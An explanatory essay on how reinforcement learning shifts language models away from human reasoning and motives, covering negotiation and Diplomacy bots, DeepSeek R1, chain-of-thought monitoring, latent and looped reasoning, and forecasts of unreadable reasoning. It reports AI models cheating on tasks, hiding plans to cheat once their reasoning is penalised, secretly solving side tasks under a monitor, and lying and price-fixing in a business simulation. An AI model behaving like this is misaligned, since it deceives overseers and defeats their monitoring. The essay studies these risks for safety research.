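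A model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may still cheat on another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and all but one model cheated. The strictest prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RL, because the companies don't publish how much RL they use or what they do to discourage cheating. A low rate of cheating could mean that a model's goal is to do the task properly, or that it has learned to expect a check. OpenAI's results on o3 are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

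### Is a score an alien goal?

People also seek scores. Students study for the exam instead of the subject, and employees find ways to meet their targets on paper. Human writing is full of such people, so a model could learn the character of an exam cheat before any RL. The Hugging Face agents often sounded like an exam cheat, or a group of them. They sounded excited to find each other, and they shared tips and helped their friends. METR (2025) had already found that AI systems often know their cheating goes against users' intentions, as human cheats usually do.

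But people usually want a score for what it brings, such as a degree or a bonus. If an exam no longer counts, most students stop cheating. A model gets nothing further from a passing score, and the agents' runs ended when they submitted their answers. If a system pursues only the score itself, in every kind of task, it has a goal that hardly any person has, even when its behaviour looks like ordinary cheating. Byrnes expects RL to produce this sort of goal.

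The present evidence fits both readings, because exam cheats and pure score-seekers behave much the same way during a test. They should differ when the score stops mattering. Researchers could credibly tell an agent that nobody will use its score, and give it an easy way to report that a task is impossible. An agent imitating a human cheat should usually report that the task is impossible, while one that seeks the score for its own sake should keep trying to raise it. The results could also differ between models, or between early and late RL in the same model.

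The inoculation experiment suggests that familiar meanings still matter somewhat. Giving the model permission to cheat didn't change what earned reward, but it greatly changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, as it might for a person who learns that breaking the rules is part of the game.

### How human a safe goal has to be

A familiar goal can still be dangerous. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations after it was told to maximize profit. Both the goal and the methods are familiar from human business.

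An unfamiliar goal needn't be dangerous either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to the argument that training will give AI systems alien motives, which would be disastrous in a superintelligence. He argues that such a system can still be safe if it follows instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The invented assistant that wants more letter "e"s could meet this standard if it never deceived anyone or resisted correction to get them, even though a thoroughly humanlike assistant that strongly wants power might not.

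This standard is less demanding than giving a system human values that would remain good however powerful it became. But the system must still behave well in situations that developers can't safely rehearse, such as a real opportunity to escape their control. Developers have to predict what it would do there from tests in which it may be thinking about the grader, as o3 did.

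## Choose training methods that keep or loosen human patterns

Developers can influence how far RL moves a model away from human ways of working. They can tie training to human examples, reward readable reasoning, reuse reasoning from earlier models, or let a model set its own problems. Ties to human behaviour help most when a system has to work with people, but they can reduce accuracy when only the answer matters.

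### Negotiation bots whose English decayed

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained small dialogue models at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own hidden point values for the items. The models first imitated 5,808 conversations between people, then trained by RL with the points they won as the reward. When both partners kept learning, they drifted away from human language. The reward didn't require English, and two models that change together can still understand each other. The paper includes no sample of the drifted text, so we can't tell whether the new wording helped them bargain.

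The researchers fixed this in two ways. They froze one partner as an imitator of people, so the learner had to keep using language the imitator understood. They also gave the learner one ordinary imitation-training update after every four RL updates. OpenAI later did something similar with InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that OpenAI mixed pretraining updates into RL to repair losses on standard language tests.

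With both restraints, the bots' language changed little. Perplexity on people's messages, where lower is more humanlike, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues also had each model rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a conversation. The message the person really sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitator and 518th for the RL model. Planning during the conversation had a much larger effect than RL. When the imitator simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing what to say, the average rank worsened to 844th.

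The restraints did not keep the model bargaining like a person. The RL model beat the frozen imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. People reached a deal with the RL model in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% with the imitator. Models trained or programmed to pursue points often repeated the same demand, and many people preferred no deal to giving in. The imitator had given in more easily, so training against it rewarded insistence that often failed with people.

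### Diplomacy programs that misjudged their partners

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe but need allies. In the version without talking, players signal their intentions through moves, such as supporting another player's army. Self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself, works well in two-player contests like Go because it can find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In Diplomacy, players can cooperate through many possible conventions, and a program trained by self-play may settle on some that no person uses.

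Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested a remedy. Their program Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but each simulated player maximized

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's strategy and τ is a fixed model of human play. This is the KL penalty described earlier, with human moves as the reference. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and a move raises the expected score by 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the move's odds can rise only about 10% above their human level. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty barely restrains the player. When planning, Diplodocus modelled the players with λ values across this range, but it usually chose its own move using the lowest. It could therefore predict fairly human behaviour from the others without copying their mistakes.

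The table compares average scores in games among programs and in a 200-game tournament where each program played with six people. An equal share would be 14.3%.

| Program | Training | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from random moves | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human-trained start | 15% | – |
| BRBot | Practice against fixed imitators of people | 18% | 23% |
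| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker minimum penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger minimum penalty | 28% | 27% |

DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, so its poor result came from having to deal with people. Starting from human play helped only slightly. As training went on, DORA and DNVI became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate and became much stronger. BRBot used much the same remedy as the negotiation bots and did well against people. But Bakhtin and colleagues caution that 50 games per program are too few to clearly separate BRBot from Diplodocus, or to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

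Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program had played. Two found Diplodocus-High the most humanlike and one chose Diplodocus-Low. One remarked that DORA didn't seem to account for vindictiveness and repeatedly played as if a neighbour wouldn't attack. Another found Diplodocus-Low very humanlike but said some of its moves were stronger than a person's and not what anyone would expect from a person. The penalty preserved enough convention for cooperation while still allowing new tactics.

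### How tight to make the tie

A developer who uses a KL penalty can set either its strength or a target for drift. Lambert explains that in the first work on RLHF for language models, a controller raised the penalty's strength (β) when the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. Each adjustment was at most 2%, so the penalty's strength would double in about 35 steps if the divergence stayed far above the target. Runs with different random starts ended with the same amount of drift, which made them easier to compare.

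The choice of reference model also matters. R1-Zero's training had a small penalty (β = 0.001), but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows drift but doesn't hold the model near human text, because it measures only the change since the last replacement. If RL made an odd word ten times as likely in each 400-step period, the word would be 100,000 times as likely after five periods, but the penalty would never reflect more than a tenfold change.

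Developers who drop the reference, as many now do for agents, worry more about differences between the copy of the model that writes the attempts and the copy that learns from them. These differences can make training collapse, so new methods ignore tokens to which the two copies assign very different probabilities. This keeps training stable, but both copies can move away from human text together.

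### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to a base model trained mostly on those two languages.

To train R1, DeepSeek started with R1-Zero's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team sampled several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote more of it, following their examples and translating any mixed-language text into the language of the question, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten reasoning and continued training it with RL.

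That RL included a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. DeepSeek tested its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept language mixing under control, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages increasingly as training continued. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the full R1.

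The scores at each stage show a larger and less even loss in performance. Besides AIME and GPQA's science questions, the table covers a Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| After SFT on rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
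| After RL with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| After SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek blames the first drop on the small number of rewritten examples. Later training restored the AIME score, but the CNMO and GPQA scores never returned to R1-Zero's level. Programming improved throughout. Because each stage changed several things at once, the lasting losses can't all be attributed to making R1 readable. But they are a reason to doubt the usual summary that making it readable barely hurt its performance.

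The rewriting also made R1 sound more human than its training justified. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says it chose this style because users find it engaging, but warns that the style may invite unwarranted trust. It says the vivid reasoning comes mainly from its own engineering. It also says R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond human priors, which the rewriting could have removed.

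In one DeepSeek run with preference rewards, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but a separate safety model scored the reasoning as well. Marjanović and Patel nevertheless found that R1 had strong safety vulnerabilities compared with its non-reasoning counterpart. R1 also still ruminated, despite its more human style.

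### Training solutions for a weaker checker

A language reward makes text look familiar, but readers may still be unable to check it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rewarded checkability more directly. A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool with confident but empty writing.

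Over the training rounds, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful solutions, although only a model had served as the checker during training. RL for correctness alone raised accuracy more than the legibility training did, but it made solutions harder for people to check. In this experiment, the legibility training kept solutions useful to human readers, though a written solution need not match the way the model found it.

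OpenAI researchers later penalized a coding model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its chain of thought (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). With enough training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer who sees cleaner reasoning should therefore check whether behaviour has improved too. Leaving the reasoning alone and training only a separate explanation can reduce this risk, but the explanation can be clear without being faithful, so it needs its own tests.

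### Style passes through reasoning traces

A model can learn a reasoning style by imitating another model's output. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1 and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 other samples and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on all of them. Part of the distilled models' style therefore comes indirectly from the annotators who rewrote R1-Zero's text.

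Each time developers train a new model to imitate an earlier one, they can edit what it learns. Filters can remove visible faults, such as mixed languages, but they can't easily remove a word whose meaning has changed. Imitation greatly reduces the training needed, since the new model doesn't have to learn long reasoning from scratch. However, it also makes the model's style poor evidence about its own training, as happened with "wait".

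### MAI-Thinking-1 as a cleaner case

A better test of what RL does would start from a model that had not been trained on another model's reasoning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to build one. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, used no text generated by language models, and tried to filter such text out of its sources. Midtraining then emphasized science, mathematics and code. Microsoft says the model had no exposure to reasoning traces before RL.

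The filtering can't have been perfect, because the web pages run to September 2025 and the public code to June 2025, and people had posted a great deal of AI-written text and code by then. Language models also helped select the data, though Microsoft let them only keep or delete passages. Still, this starting point is much cleaner than that of R1 or Olmo 3.

Foreign words still appeared as the model wrote longer chains of thought during RL, and they coincided with instability in training. Inheritance from another reasoning model therefore probably doesn't explain all language mixing. Microsoft found that it could prevent isolated foreign words about equally well by excluding the least likely tokens when the model wrote its attempts. This suggests that the model sampled some of these words by chance, and RL could have reinforced them if they appeared in successful attempts.

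Microsoft also added a language reward, which subtracted 0.0025 for each non-English word, up to a maximum of 0.5. DeepSeek's reward depended on the proportion of foreign words, so ten of them in a 10,000-word chain of thought would lower the reward by 0.001. Under Microsoft's rule, they would lower it by 0.025, however long the text was. For most of training, Microsoft also penalized length, but more lightly on hard problems. An attempt that used half the allowed length lost 0.1 on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, and about 0.013 on one it solved 10% of the time.

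The later stages make the finished model a less clear example. When a run collapsed or a better base became available, Microsoft fine-tuned a midtrained model on about a million successful traces from its earlier RL and continued training from there. It trained three specialist models this way: one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' traces and finished with a short round of RL. The model's habits could therefore have passed through several rounds of imitation, though the traces came from models in the same family.

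Microsoft AI compared weaker and stronger versions to show how the reasoning changed. One AIME problem is to count the triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The weaker version wrongly assumed that cubing only rearranges the remainders not divisible by 3, which would make the problem much easier. The stronger version worked out that cubes of numbers not divisible by 3 always leave a remainder of 1 or 8 when divided by 9. On another problem, the stronger version flagged its own argument as possibly wrong and tested it on a grid with a single square. In coding tasks, stronger versions looked for evidence before editing and ran the tests afterwards.

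These are the habits of a careful student or engineer, written in readable English. RL apparently made this model's written steps more like a competent person's. But the evidence is limited to examples that Microsoft chose, and the training rewarded English. "Wait" appears in excerpts from both weaker and stronger versions. People write it too, so its presence doesn't contradict the finding that many models picked up the habit from reasoning traces. Counts from the base model and the first RL run, before any fine-tuning on traces, would be more informative.

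After this process, the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. A developer evidently doesn't need to copy another company's reasoning to get high scores, but Microsoft had to run thousands of RL steps to build abilities that distillation provides quickly.

### Self-play without human problems

MAI-Thinking-1 still trained on millions of problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removed these too. A single model wrote puzzles based on small Python programs, then solved them by predicting a program's output, finding an input that would give a certain output, or writing a program to match examples. Running the code checked its answers. The model also earned a reward for each puzzle it set, equal to the share of attempts that failed, except that puzzles it never solved earned nothing. A puzzle it solved in a quarter of attempts earned 0.75, and one it always solved earned nothing.

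A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests, and did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. "Zero" means only that the model trained without human-selected practice problems. It had already learned Python, mathematics and English from pretraining, so it was closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero.

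*R-Zero* (2025) extended the idea to mathematics questions that no program could check. One copy of a model wrote questions and received the highest reward when a second copy solved them about half the time. The second copy learned to give the most common answer among its attempts. This improved scores at first, but it can also reinforce a mistake that most attempts share. Over three rounds, as the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

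The reasoning in these experiments did not clearly become stranger. The models in *Absolute Zero* began to write step-by-step plans as comments in their code, as many programmers do. A version based on Llama produced one alarming passage about outsmarting machines and less intelligent people. But that idea is familiar from science fiction, and one passage isn't enough to show that self-play caused it. Neither study systematically measured whether people could still follow the reasoning, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters.

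The negotiation bots suggest that longer self-play would be most likely to go wrong in natural language. Python's rules stay the same throughout training, so code that drifts too far stops working, but English comments and chains of thought have no such check. When two copies of a model write and answer questions in words, as in *R-Zero*, even the questions could drift as long as both copies understood them. A frozen partner that has learned only from people could reveal this drift, because it would understand the questions less well.

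## Check forecasts of further drift

The self-play experiments were too short, and their models too small, to show where much more RL would lead. Several well-known researchers have made forecasts anyway. Most lack a date or a measure, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether a forecast has come true.

### Five forecasts and the reasons for them

In September 2024, days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, company co-founder Andrej Karpathy remarked that models will stop thinking in English once developers do RL properly. A reward for correct results gives English no advantage over any other medium.

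In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, predict that AI agents will learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, because agents can't learn from human data what people don't know. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems to find better ones through experience.

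The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In March 2027 of the scenario, a leading company's model begins to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Kokotajlo's team expected this to become worthwhile as the techniques improved and post-training took up a larger share of training.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, expects readable reasoning to last longer. He explained why in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin dates to December 4, 2025. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can do only a limited number of steps before it produces a word, so it has to write down its work on hard problems. Pretraining makes that writing humanlike, so models are "born speaking English", and RL is too inefficient to build a whole new language soon. Shah still expects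 monitoring of written reasoning to fail eventually, and his median estimate is four or five years.

In July 2026, Byrnes predicted that more RL would dilute the human motives that models learn from imitation, but said he didn't know how fast.

### Two forecasts in checkable form

A checkable forecast specifies the kind of human-likeness, the model, the measure and the date. The table gives possible checkable versions of two of the forecasts. Neither Karpathy nor Byrnes has agreed to these terms.

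| | Karpathy: RL ends English reasoning | Byrnes: RL erodes human motives |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Steps, as the model writes them | Goals |
| Model | The strongest public model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | One open model, saved at ten points during a long run of outcome-based RL |
| Measure | Accuracy on hard problems after someone translates the first half of the reasoning into plain English | How often it cheats on new tasks when nobody will use the score and it can report a task as impossible |
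| Date | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| Correct if | In at least two models, translation loses at least half as much accuracy as deletion | The cheating rate at least doubles between the first and last saved versions |

If a model solves 80% of the problems normally and 50% when researchers delete the first half of its reasoning, its accuracy would have to fall to 65% or lower after translation for Karpathy's forecast to hold. Researchers would also need to make the control edits to ordinary passages described earlier.

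A fair test of Byrnes's forecast requires every saved version of the model to be able to cheat. Otherwise, a rise in cheating that came from growing skill could be mistaken for a change in motives. The developer must also not add training against cheating during the run. If the rate of cheating stayed flat while the model's skill kept rising, that would be evidence against his forecast.

### Why cheap pretraining favours words

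In pretraining, the developer already has the whole text. A transformer can process all 1,000 tokens of a passage at once because each position needs only the earlier words. If each position also needed the model's final internal state from the previous position, the model would have to process the tokens one at a time. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to pretraining models with this dependency, because parallel processing is what makes transformers efficient to train.

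RL has less parallelism to lose. A model already writes its attempts one token at a time, so passing an internal state along with each word adds little delay. (The update afterwards does lose something, because a standard transformer can process a finished attempt in parallel.)

To see how the balance could shift, suppose passing internal states forward triples the cost of pretraining but leaves the cost of RL unchanged.

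| Pretraining's share of compute | RL's share | Total cost with internal states |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.6 times as much |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 times as much |
| 20% | 80% | 1.4 times as much |

In the first case, the new design has to be worth 2.6 times the compute, and in the last only 1.4 times. The first row uses the rough 20% estimate for RL that Byrnes adopted. Developers also have a reason to keep the amount of pretraining large, since the chess models that predicted human games better before RL gained more from it.

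### How a model can reason without words

Latent reasoning carries information from step to step in a model's internal numbers. Coconut, a design that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each token of the question into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through its layers.
2. The top layer produces a new vector for the last position. An ordinary model would use it to calculate the probability of every possible next token, then pick one.
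3. Coconut skips that choice and feeds the vector itself back into the bottom layer as the next input.
4. It repeats this for a number of steps, then returns to ordinary words for the answer.

A token carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536. A model may use little of that capacity, but it no longer has to choose a single token at each step.

Latent reasoning also allows much longer chains of hidden calculation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest series of operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can perform between readable steps. They count work done in parallel only once. Adding four numbers therefore has a depth of two, because the two pairs can be added at the same time. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate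 an upper limit of:

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling T adds only 20 operations to the limit, which is 11,662 at the model's maximum length. If a model of this size reasoned through 1,000 unreadable vectors in a row, the limit would be around 11.7 million.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a measure that developers could report before they train a model. A step counts as readable only if it produces tokens whose meanings come from pretraining. By this measure, depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly in line with their number of layers. They deliberately left RL out of the measure, so it would detect a switch to a design like Coconut but not a gradual change in what a model's words mean.

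### Newer designs reduce the cost

Three designs from 2026 pass internal states forward without processing each training text strictly one token at a time. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* calculates approximate states for the whole text at once, then updates interleaved groups of positions one group at a time. *Full-bandwidth transformer* uses words and vectors side by side. During training, it processes the whole text repeatedly, each time giving every position its predecessor's state from the previous pass. The states settled after three passes, which could explain a tripled cost like the one in the example.

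*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes a way to avoid the repeated passes. An existing language model prepares a state for every position in advance, based on its next-word predictions. The new model learns to predict both the next word and the next state, so pretraining stays fully parallel. After training, it uses its own predicted states. If this works as well in the largest models, latent reasoning could become attractive even if RL's share of compute stops growing.

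A model's thoughts may still be readable even if training takes less compute. Shah says some follow-up work to Coconut found that unrestricted vectors performed worse than vectors restricted to a mixture of possible words. He thinks models reason best in the medium they learned in pretraining. A reader can inspect the most likely words in such a mixture, and researchers can delete all but the top two to check whether the rest mattered. Shah expects these checks to stop working if RL shapes the vectors for long enough.

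*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a Google model that revises its text over several rounds. The model passes vectors between rounds, but its design pulls them towards the vectors for ordinary words, and it keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought. The researchers warn that a large amount of outcome-based RL could make the model less transparent.

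### What is known about OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was a looped transformer. Raschka explains looping using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that sends each token through the same 22 blocks of layers twice before choosing the next word as usual. This gives it the depth of 44 blocks while storing the weights of only 22. Looping adds hidden calculation per word, but unlike Coconut it doesn't replace the words between steps.

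Astra, a looped model from OpenAI, still writes a chain of thought that OpenAI monitors, contrary to the claim in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Several experts Kahn describes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

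Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that more ordinary layers would also be consistent with Pachocki's statement.

Some looped models can run more loops after training than they usually did during it. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, designed theirs for this purpose. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* therefore treats the number of loops as something competition could push a developer to increase. But adding loops may not be worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought little improvement, slowed training and made it less stable.

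Astra can solve much harder problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on competition mathematics. Without a chain of thought, Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty rated at 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

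Astra's written reasoning is also less useful to a monitor. According to The Stack, OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought that often leave out evidence of misbehaviour, and is confident that architectural changes aren't the cause. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) partly attributes this to better pretraining, which lets models do more without words. Shah's argument relies on pretraining to keep reasoning readable, but evidently better pretraining can also make written reasoning less necessary.

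Harder problems still seem to require written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it did programming work. These problems normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected this.

### What could keep reasoning in words

Besides cost, developers have another reason to keep reasoning readable, since it helps them find out what their models are doing. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were among those who put their names to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on the safety value of models that think in human language. Shah and Kokotajlo favour an industry standard because a company that acts alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. But Kahn notes that hidden reasoning has commercial advantages too, as looping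 can save computing power and obscuring part of a model's reasoning makes the model harder for competitors to copy.

OpenAI says it doesn't train its leading models' chains of thought directly, to avoid giving the models an incentive to hide misbehaviour. That approach doesn't reward readability, either. A language reward like DeepSeek's does, but it trains the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI is trying to avoid.

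Models also used to seem unable to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions such as avoiding certain words while thinking, and none of the leading models complied more than 15.4% of the time. Compliance fell more than tenfold during RL on an Olmo 3 model. But in the AI Security Institute's later test, Astra complied 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, and Astra had less control when it reasoned for longer, but a model's inability to disguise its reasoning is no longer a dependable safeguard.

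Ordinary language can also be made much denser. "Since n is even, we can write n as 2k for some whole number k" takes 15 words. "n even, so n = 2k" conveys the same step in six words and symbols, and any mathematician can read it. A private language would therefore have to improve on compact notes, not just on polished prose. The AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and contained more phrases with unclear meanings, but was still generally understandable.

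### The record to December 2026

| Forecast | Deadline | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: proper RL ends English reasoning | None | Leading models whose reasoning outsiders have examined still mostly use readable language |
| Silver and Sutton: agents learn mostly from experience and find better media for thought | None | RL has grown, but no leading model is known to have replaced language |
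| *AI 2027*: a leading model reasons in vectors | March 2027 | Not yet due, and Astra's reported loops would not be enough |
| Shah: monitoring of written reasoning lasts a median of four to five years | Around 2030 | On course for readability, but the reasoning has become less informative |
| Byrnes: more RL erodes human motives | None | No clear test, because companies don't publish comparable versions or amounts of RL |

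No evidence could disprove Karpathy's remark as he worded it. If a model still thinks in English, someone can always say that its developer hasn't done RL properly. Silver and Sutton's claim about language has a similar problem. It has no deadline, so someone can always say that the better medium hasn't been found yet.

Shah's forecast was a median, so a failure of monitoring in 2027 would count against it but wouldn't prove it wrong. Evidence from the first year supports his view that RL wouldn't soon create an unreadable language. It also shows that monitoring can weaken while the language stays readable, if a model no longer needs to write down the important part of its reasoning.
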